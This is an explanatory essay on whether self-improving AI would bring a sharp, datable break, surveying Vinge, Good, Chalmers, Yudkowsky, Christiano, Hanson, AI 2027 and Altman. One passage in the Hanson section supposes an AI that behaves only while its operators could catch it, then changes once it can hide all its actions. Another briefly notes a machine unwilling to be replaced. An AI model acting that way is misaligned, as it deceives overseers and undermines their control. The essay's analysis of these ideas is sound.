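# The technological singularity: would self-improving AI make a sharp break, and could anyone date it afterwards?

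## What the singularity means, and three claims about dating it

The technological singularity is a supposed point or period at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and changes the course of history. Writers who expect it usually argue that once AI systems can build better AI systems, progress will no longer be limited by human brains. They disagree about whether the change would take hours or decades, whether it would appear as a break in any record, and whether a historian could later say when it happened. Some of this disagreement arises because the word "singularity" has meant several things since the 1950s.

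### The history of the word

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam put the word "singularity" into print in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article on his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. His one-sentence account does not mention thinking machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word.

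Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the word to machines. The earliest use listed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni*, which compared the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole because nobody can see past either. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, Vinge traced the phrase "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel and said von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing". *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) had already explained that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary but very fast progress in mind, whereas for Vinge the essence was the creation of a superhuman intellect. Vinge also wrote in that essay that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to that window in *The Technological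 Singularity* (2010).

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public and changed it again. In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), he defined the singularity as a "future period" of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Because it is a period, it has no single date. Growth rates also stay finite, although they are so extreme that to ordinary humans they would appear to "rupture the fabric of human history". According to the publisher's summary of the sequel, Penguin's *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, but the Singularity is the joining of human brains to AI by 2045. Vinge would have chosen the earlier date, so two people could accept Kurzweil's whole forecast and still date the singularity some fifteen years apart.

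### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tried to clear up the confusion in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that works on those risks. He distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil's school of accelerating change starts from the observation that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

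Yudkowsky named the second school, Vinge's, the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole. It holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that better minds would make a future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is wholly unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing at its level.

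The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds design still smarter ones, and Yudkowsky shares it. In the strong form of the idea, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until physical limits stop the process.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the event horizon claim that no one can forecast beyond that arrival. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, since progress would by then have outpaced the old trend.

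The three ideas have different consequences for dating. On a smooth curve no day stands out, so a believer in accelerating change has to choose a threshold to date, such as the year in which a computer matches a brain. An event horizon limits forecasts made beforehand, but it need not stop historians from dating the change afterwards, if they can understand the period. An explosion has something more like a beginning, when each improvement starts to trigger more than one further improvement on average, although the average could pass one gradually without anyone measuring it.

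Yudkowsky's third school depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next, whether or not humans still take part. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use the term more strictly, for a system that improves its own capacity to improve. In their terms, recursive self-improvement drives an intelligence explosion, and that process leads to a supposed end state, the singularity.

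Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. A laboratory whose AI systems help to write their successors already has recursive self-improvement, but an intelligence explosion also requires capability to grow faster and faster. If the pace of progress doubles once and then holds steady, the laboratory has gained a great deal, but it has not had an intelligence explosion.

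Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly equalling human researchers to far surpassing them. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) contrasted a soft take-off, which lasts years, with a hard one, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Arguments about take-off rely heavily on two kinds of growth, exponential and hyperbolic. Exponential growth adds a constant percentage per unit of time, so the doubling time never changes. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, gives the example of bacteria with unlimited food, which go from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 with the same few hours between steps, no matter how many there are. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast as the quantity grows that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is a mathematical singularity, which is different from the technological one.

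Here are two quantities that both start at 1 and both take ten years to double for the first time.

| Size | Year in which exponential growth reaches it | Year in which hyperbolic growth reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 32 | 50 | 19.375 |

At year 10 the two totals are the same. But in the right-hand column each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit before year 20. The exponential quantity is 4 in year 20 and about a million in year 200, and it never reaches infinity. The "double" exponential growth that Kurzweil often finds in technology, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially, never reaches infinity either.

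The best-known hyperbolic formula has just reached its end date. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to nearly two thousand years of world population estimates and announced that it would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reported that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and that the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way. The curve itself was serious. Hart explains that people, unlike bacteria, can think, so a growing population can keep finding ways to support still more people. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, lists the doubling times that follow from the formula: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016, and six months by the end of 2025. Each is roughly half the time then left before the formula reaches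 infinity, as in the table.

The formula did well for about three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. The world population is now a little over 8 billion. A hyperbolic fit to anything physical has to fail before its final date, because nothing physical becomes infinite. A good fit does show that growth sped up over the period the data cover. Vinge pointed out in his 2005 notes that in mathematics, where the word comes from, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and nothing there has to become infinite.

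### Speed, continuity and datability

Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads on a lake. They cover less than 1 percent of it when the owner leaves on holiday and all of it when he returns a few weeks later, because seven doublings multiply the cover 128-fold. If the pads double every three days, this takes three weeks. The change is fast but continuous. The owner saw a jump only because he didn't see the lake while he was away. The pads never spread further in a day than an observer would have expected from their earlier growth.

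Now suppose somebody tips in a cartload of pads, and the cover goes from 1 percent to 8 percent overnight. That is three doublings, or nine days' growth, in one night. A jump this far above the earlier trend is called a discontinuity. In technology, the size of a discontinuity is also measured in time, as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to reach the same level. A discontinuity can happen even when growth is otherwise slow. If the pads had hardly grown before or after the cartload, the overnight jump would still have been a discontinuity.

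The growth rate could also change, which matters a good deal for AI. A warm spell might permanently cut the doubling time from three days to a day and a half. The cover would never jump, but its trend would be steeper from then on. This is a trend break, and anyone with daily measurements could find roughly when it began.

A change is datable in hindsight if later observers with good records could agree on a date or a narrow range of dates. Jumps and trend breaks help, but the undisturbed lake has neither. The point where its chart appears to bend sharply upward, which Kurzweil calls the "knee of the curve", depends on the chart's scale. If the chart is redrawn for a lake 128 times as large, the knee appears three weeks later. Observers could still date the covering of the lake to the day the pads reached half of it, provided they agreed that half was what mattered.

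That proviso is hard to meet with AI, because several things could pass from humans to machines at different times. Machines took over some tasks long ago. In 2005 Kurzweil listed reading electrocardiograms and landing aircraft among them. His list also included decisions about credit and about the tactics of automated weapons, so in narrow fields decisions passed to machines well before machines could do research. The order could also be reversed. A laboratory might hand over nearly all the research for its next AI system while its managers still decide what to train, what to release and when to stop.

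Even research would not be handed over to AI all at once. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the self-improvement loop into software, chip technology and chip production. AI would probably automate software first, where the main delay is training new models, and chip production last, where new factories have to be built. Each handover might have a sharp date, but the transition as a whole might still lack one that everyone accepts.

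### Three claims about time

Someone who says that the singularity will have no date could mean any of the following:

(a) People inside the transition do not notice it.

(b) Later observers cannot agree when it happened.

(c) There was no break to date.

These claims call for different evidence. What people wrote and did at the time bears on (a). Testing (b) requires comparing the dates that different historians propose and different measurements imply. Testing (c) requires checking the measurements for a jump or a lasting change of slope.

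Claim (a) can be true while (b) and (c) are false, as world population shows. Annual growth peaked at 2.3 percent in 1963 and has since fallen to 0.9 percent, according to Our World in Data. Its article *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* uses United Nations figures to show this change from a long acceleration to a slowdown. Von Foerster published three years before the peak. By Shendruk's account, public fear of runaway growth came to a head in 1968, five years after the peak, with the bestseller *The Population Bomb*. People who lived through the change worried about its opposite, and anyone with the UN's figures can now identify the year it happened.

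It is admittedly an easy case, because demographers agree on what to count. The Extropians, a futurist movement, once defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. Yudkowsky dismissed this as a definition without an argument behind it, which seems fair. But a singularity in that sense could be dated as easily as the 1963 peak, once the slowdown had set in.

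Failing to notice an event is also different from failing to foresee it. Vinge thought in 1993 that the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved. This doesn't support (a), because people who are surprised have noticed something.

Either of claims (b) and (c) can also be true without the other. Historians might find clear breaks in software, chip production and who makes the decisions, each years apart, and never agree on which was the transition. Then (b) would be true and (c) false. The undisturbed lake is the opposite case, because it has no break but everyone can accept a date once they agree on a threshold. Vinge stated a version of (b) in 2005 when he wrote that the beginning and end of a soft take-off might be "a matter of debate", which leaves (c) open.

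How narrow a range of dates has to be depends partly on who is asking. By 2010 Vinge had come to think that the singularity might resemble the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago. He put "sudden" in quotation marks because the explosion took millions of years. No animal alive at the time could have noticed it, but palaeontologists still treat it as an event with a place in the fossil record. Vinge thought the coming change might produce as much variety within decades. A history of life on Earth would treat those decades as a single date, but a historian of the twenty-first century might search them year by year and find no agreed date for the singularity.

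## The case that self-improving AI brings a sharp break

People who expect a sharp break argue that farming, writing, science and computers made people richer and better informed, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger or faster brain, as an AI system could. Once AI systems are good enough at designing AI systems, each improvement would help them find the next, and the pace of past progress would no longer be a guide to the future. On this view, the change begins when machines reach some level of ability, and it could then be over in years or even days.

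### Good's argument

Good had the main idea by 1959. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". The version that later writers quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Laid out in steps, Good's argument runs:

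1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

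The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it should be able to build one better than itself.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design a better one, but that depends on how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to design. Suppose each machine takes a year to design a successor that is 10 percent more capable. Capability then doubles about every seven years, and the growth rate never rises. Or suppose, as Chalmers does when he considers objections, that the gains start at 10 percent and halve each round. Capability then never gets more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Step 3 is true in both cases, but the growth rate rises only if the gains get larger or the rounds get shorter.

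Good may have meant very fast growth rather than growth that keeps accelerating. His earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) explained "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which a very high but steady rate would satisfy. The essay also gives his reason for expecting little delay near the human level. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

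Good considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely. He guessed 1978 for the date, though by 1965 he was saying only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, which counts against his estimate of how hard the lizard would be but doesn't tell us what happens after it.

### Vinge's thirty years

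In his 1993 essay, Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence and took their number as a further reason for confidence that it would arrive. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces might join people to computers so closely that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human intellect directly. Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making people intelligent.

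Every route except the biological one depends heavily on hardware, and Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computers. In the abstract, he predicts that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, or by 2023, and that the human era will end shortly after. In the body of the essay, he gives a range of 2005 to 2030.

By 2026, Vinge's thirty years are up and his window has four years left. It is hard to judge whether the means existed by 2023 until somebody has used them. But Vinge also predicted that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements. The result would be a golden age and an end of progress. That didn't happen. Processor clock speeds stalled in the middle of the decade, but chip designers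 turned to parallel processing and computing power kept growing.

Vinge also expected automation to move into higher and higher-level jobs, and talk of the singularity to become commonplace. Both are now familiar, and the major AI laboratories are investing heavily in systems that refine their own prompts, tools and parameters, as Zhang and colleagues describe. His forecast has therefore held up better than Good's. But we would see much the same signs if AI were improving at a steady exponential rate and no runaway were coming.

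Vinge argues that prediction fails beyond the singularity because faster thinking would greatly speed up change. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through a "what if" in their heads. In his view, machines that run such simulations faster still would be as far from our past as we are from the lower animals, and developments that people expected in a million years might arrive within a century.

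Speed alone would not make such a future unintelligible, though. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs faster, and we can guess what it would do because we know what people do with more time. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from human intelligence in kind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. If superhuman minds are as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, our forecasts are useless, but an incomprehensible future could still arrive gradually.

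### Chalmers's version and its escape clauses

Chalmers wanted an argument whose opponents would have to say which premise they rejected. He defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step of his argument holds only if no "defeater" gets in the way:

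1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

For premise 1, Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. Premise 2 depends on how people first build AI. Refining some methods of making intelligent beings doesn't make the results more intelligent, and Chalmers gave human reproduction as an example. But programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm, so AI built in either way should soon lead to AI+.

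Premise 3 is Good's leap, and it rests on what Chalmers named the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the gains never shrink, and 49 rounds multiply intelligence a hundredfold.

The thesis specifies the gain per round but not the generation time, or how long each round takes. Chalmers based his argument for speed on a separate idea that Ray Solomonoff had set out in 1985. Suppose designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so speed grows hyperbolically and reaches a mathematical singularity after four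 years. The laws of physics rule that out, but Chalmers thought the process could still go far beyond human capacity before reaching physical limits.

He called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answered that small differences in ability can have large effects. Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but one inventor's success doesn't show how much harder the next invention is. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that growth assumptions of this kind are scientifically implausible.

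Chalmers also admitted that the conclusion depends on how we measure intelligence. If the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic version of the first, so the scale has to match our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent. He also offered a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence, in which systems use a narrower ability, such as programming, to build systems that have more of it. Other traits would then grow explosively only if they rose along with programming ability. Chalmers found this more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

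A defeater, in Chalmers's sense, is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A war or an energy shortage might do it. People might decide against building AI+, or forbid it, and an AI+ might decline to build a successor. (Good had worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.) Chalmers thought such failures of motivation were the most likely defeaters. Vinge had already argued that a ban would fail, because automation gives such a competitive advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else develops it first. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

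Chalmers defended a milder claim than a sharp break. He stipulated that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years of 2010. Someone could accept every premise of his argument and still expect superintelligence to arrive in small steps over half a century.

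### Yudkowsky and the chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the proportionality thesis into a question about returns on investment. He asked how much further improvement an AI system gets from using its thinking to improve its own thinking. He introduced the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. A chain reaction grows if k, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron, is above one, and dies down if k is below one.

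Enrico Fermi's team approached the threshold of a self-sustaining chain reaction by sliding a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. Each time they moved the rod, the neutron level rose and then settled. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered it out another twelve inches and predicted that the level would not settle this time. The level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. A small change at the threshold had made the pile behave in a different way, and Fermi could time the change because he knew what to measure.

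Yudkowsky described three cases for AI. If k is below one, self-improvement fizzles out, perhaps because ten times as much work yields only one more unit of improvement. If k is just above one, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. If k is well above one and the returns come quickly, there is an intelligence explosion.

The pile also shows that the speed of an explosion depends on generation time as much as on the size of the gains. Fermi's k was 1.0006, and the neutron level took two minutes to double because a small fraction of the neutrons came from slowly decaying fission products. Had k been 1.0006 without counting those delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1 percent an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second multiplies the stake more than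 6,000-fold in a year. He therefore expected a self-improving AI to rewrite its software and rent more computers long before it built a chip factory.

Even a fast chain reaction in a nuclear pile grows only exponentially if k, the number of new fissions each fission causes, stays constant above 1. For the growth rate of a self-improving AI to rise, its gains have to raise k or shorten the rounds, and Yudkowsky thought an AI would do both. He also observed that an intelligent agent works around obstacles, whereas uranium bricks don't push the control rod back out. He expected systems either to stall without outside help or to break through, with few in between.

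Von Neumann had proposed a similar threshold for machines that build machines. Below a certain complexity, each machine can build only simpler ones, but above it the process can become "explosive". Zhang and colleagues, who quote him, judge that current language models are still below a threshold like this, because most autonomous self-improvement loops level off after a few rounds. Some of their main evidence comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field. The evidence fits Yudkowsky's prediction that weak systems stall, but it is equally consistent with every loop levelling off, even in stronger systems.

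### From apes to humans

Vinge had called the rise of humankind his best analogy for the singularity. Yudkowsky used the same event as evidence about how much is needed for each gain in intelligence. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans have been to the Moon. As far as he could tell from the fossil record, evolution did not need ten times as long for each further step in intelligence. It also did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size. He therefore rejected models in which every modest gain requires exponentially more hardware.

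His more careful argument starts from the energy the human brain uses, about 20 percent of the body's supply. When a mutation let ancestral brains do the same thinking with less energy, evolution could have shrunk the brain and used the saved energy elsewhere, for instance in the immune system, but brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concluded that extra thinking was still well worth the energy. Natural selection improved brains from outside, with roughly constant pressure. A self-improving AI would get better at improving itself as it became more intelligent, so it should make the same gains faster and faster.

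He conceded that part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may be a one-time gain. People can talk and write, so knowledge builds up over generations, and a species may be able to cross that threshold only once. But humans may have only just crossed it. AI systems could copy themselves and pass on whole skills, which human teachers can't do.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, gave an influential reply in a 2018 essay that he and Yudkowsky later debated, and which Ngo (2020) quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. It argues that evolution selected individual chimpanzees for having offspring, not for technology, science or culture. A chimpanzee gains little from abilities that mainly help large groups over many generations, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could go unused for a long time. When evolution happened to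 make those changes, technology improved suddenly, even though fitness, which evolution was selecting for, had changed continuously. AI developers try to make useful systems from the beginning, so usefulness should rise without such a jump.

Ngo answered that culture may be of little use until an animal's other abilities are good enough, so the leap may not have been an oversight of evolution. If an animal copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, a chain of copying lasts about ten steps. At 95 percent it lasts about twenty, so a small improvement in copying doubles how long a skill survives. AI abilities could depend on one another in the same way, so AI's usefulness could rise abruptly even if developers were already working to increase it.

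Developers can also overlook good ideas. Ngo's example is neural networks, which the field dismissed for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. If a neglected idea works better with more computing power, finding it after computing power has grown makes the jump bigger. Developers may also train for tasks that are easy to measure and get other abilities as a by-product, much as evolution did. Ngo gave only a 30 percent chance that humans would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. He still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast take-off, because so many other considerations affect the question.

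Rohin Shah, in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, defended Christiano with an example. A physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity may learn it very quickly. Someone who tested only the physicist's algebra would see a leap, but they shouldn't expect one in physics, which the physicist had been studying all along. Shah thinks the important factor is what the process selects for, not how clever it is.

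Christiano's reply seems persuasive for abilities that developers already test and sell, but it is weaker for those nobody thought to test. Skill at improving AI may have been one of these until laboratories began to measure it.

Another version of the analogy compares processes instead of brains. Evolution built human learning, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could. Training might likewise produce something inside an AI that learns faster than training does. Pope describes and rejects this version in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

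### Recent forecasts

The version researchers now discuss most is narrower than Good's. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop that runs on software improvements alone, with a constant amount of hardware. If such a loop is possible, a shortage of chips would not hold back the explosion, and dangerous abilities could appear before anyone had prepared for them.

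Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland quantified such a loop in the take-off forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. For each milestone, they estimated how many times faster AI would make progress in algorithms than human researchers working alone.

| Milestone | What the AI system can do | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineers, faster and more cheaply | 5 |
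| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best AI researchers, faster and more cheaply | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best humans | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best humans | 2,000 |

AI 2027 estimates how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divides that time by how much AI speeds up the research. At a speed-up of 25, a step that would take people ten years takes about five months. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows within a year.

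Their group's later AI Futures Model keeps most of these milestones but calls the first one the automated coder. Its first version put full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier model had, mainly because the developers now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than new ideas get harder to find.

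Even with the original numbers, the change would be very fast but could still be continuous. At a speed-up of 250, a month brings about 21 years of progress at the old rate, which would look like an enormous jump to someone who checked once a month. Someone who checked every day would see about eight months' worth of progress at a time. The arguments from Good onwards support the possibility of such an acceleration, provided that returns hold up and the rounds are short. They don't imply a discontinuity without some further event, such as the late discovery of a neglected idea. Yudkowsky described another such event, in which a group runs a design already capable of improving itself on a hundred thousand times as much computing power.

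## The case that change will be fast but continuous

Gradualists, who expect continuous change, doubt that any group will get the chance to make the leap in computing power that Yudkowsky described. Someone would most likely have run a similar design on ten times the power first, then on a hundred times, and sold the results. They can agree with Good and Yudkowsky about where AI is heading, and even about how soon it will get there, but they disagree about what the world will look like just before it does.

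### Christiano's two doublings

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that a worse version of a technology usually comes before a good one because it is easier to build. It adds that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would be almost as useful, so it would change the world almost as much. Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, and expected an AI that improves itself rapidly to be preceded by one that does so more slowly. He thought this pattern had held very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

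Christiano used total world output to make the disagreement measurable. He predicted that output would double over some four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. At a steady 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 percent. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise every take-off would fit the prediction, because output also doubles over any four years of growth that include a one-year doubling.

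Here are two invented economies that both start at 100 and both double within a single year for the first time in year 9.

| Year | Gradual economy: growth | Gradual economy: output | Sudden economy: growth | Sudden economy: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 104 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 110 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 9% | 120 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 14% | 137 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 20% | 164 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 30% | 214 | 3% | 119 |
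| 7 | 45% | 310 | 5% | 125 |
| 8 | 70% | 527 | 10% | 138 |
| 9 | 100% | 1,054 | 100% | 276 |

The gradual economy more than doubles between the end of year 3 and the end of year 7, so Christiano would call its take-off slow. The sudden economy grows by less than a quarter in the four years before year 9, which makes its take-off fast by his definition.

The labels are a little misleading, because a "slow" take-off brings more change sooner. By the end of year 8 the gradual economy is almost four times as large as the sudden one. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky objected that this comparison assumes superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases. People who expect a slow take-off usually expect superintelligence later, so year 9 in their scenario should be further away.

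A slow take-off could also feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can replace people in any work, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year while human output stays constant. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from matching human output to three times as much, since the total then goes from two units to four. In the four years before that, total output grows by about 2, 7, 20 and 50 percent, which together fall just short of a doubling. A little growth in human output would make up the difference. So an economy could go from ordinary growth to 100 percent a year within five years and still just pass Christiano's test.

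### Hanson's many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson defended gradual change in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the debate is almost iconic among transhumanists, and Christiano later took over Hanson's side.

Hanson argued that technology grows through a great many small innovations, and that no firm makes more than a fraction of them. Firms buy tools from one another, hire one another's staff and copy whatever works. An AI project would likewise need a lot of knowledge that others had worked out, and its own discoveries would leak to its rivals. The whole economy might speed up enormously, but one project could not go from ordinary to dominant while everyone else made no progress.

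Hanson also expected the first AIs to be uploads, which are computer copies of human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, and according to Astral Codex Ten, this probably makes his position less relevant. But the argument about small innovations doesn't depend on uploads, and it should apply to any AI that needs many separate improvements.

Yudkowsky replies that a small innovation can have a very large effect. In the 2021 debate, his example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He thought it added very little to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go-playing strength. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value.

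Thresholds in the outside world can have the same effect. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it does from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would probably catch it if it didn't. A version that can hide everything might arrive only hours later, and it would have no such reason. A smooth rise in the ability to hide could therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Fermi's nuclear pile, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical. He argued that people can always point to some earlier version afterwards, but that it may have had almost none of the impact.

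He also thought recursive self-improvement would make AI unlike anything in business history, because an AI could read its own source code, copy itself and experiment on the copies, which people cannot do. This is a real difference from Hanson's firms, but Christiano can still argue that an AI which does these things badly will come before one which does them well. The disagreement is then about how much the weaker AI achieves, and how long it has before the stronger one arrives.

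World output figures may not settle this disagreement in time. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. Ordinary growth is therefore consistent with his view, but it doesn't refute Christiano's, which would be refuted only if output doubled in one year without first having doubled over four years.

The two men found one earlier event on which their forecasts differed. In late 2021 Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave it less than 4 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least four times as likely as Christiano had, so the result favours his forecasting. It is weaker evidence of a sharp break, because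 Christiano had also said that AI could win a gold medal well before it had a massive effect on the economy.

### Altman's smooth curve

*The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes how continuous change might feel to people living through it. They are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. In Altman's words, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes." He asks readers to compare how a prediction of something close to human-level AI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually felt.

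Altman explains this with an exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". Suppose some ability doubles every year. Five years from now it will be 32 times its present level, and five years ago it was at about 3 percent of that level. Someone who makes the same comparison ten years later will get the same two numbers, so no year stands out as the one in which everything changed.

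Parts of Altman's essay, however, don't fit a single exponential. He considers what would happen if AI let researchers do ten years' work in a year, or in a month, and calls the present use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also describes other feedback loops, in which profits from AI pay for more data centres and robots build more robots. If these loops raised the growth rate, the curve would become steeper than a single exponential, and later observers might find a break in the trend. The change would still be continuous, but the view from inside that Altman describes would differ from year to year.

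People can also adapt within months to a change that took a day, so getting used to something doesn't show that it arrived gradually. Altman's examples support claim (a), that people inside the transition may not notice it, but they are little evidence of whether the measurements contain a break.

Altman expected 2026 to bring AI systems that could work out novel insights, and in mathematics it did. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that OpenAI announced in September that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and then released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in October. Klainerman, a mathematician, still rejects Altman's claim that we are already past the event horizon, arguing that AI has yet to sustain its own improvement without people.

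### Jumps in earlier technologies

People can at least check Christiano's claim about the history of technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, did so by looking for exceptions. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a sudden jump, then looked for quantities with historical data, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 of these trends in about 21 areas.

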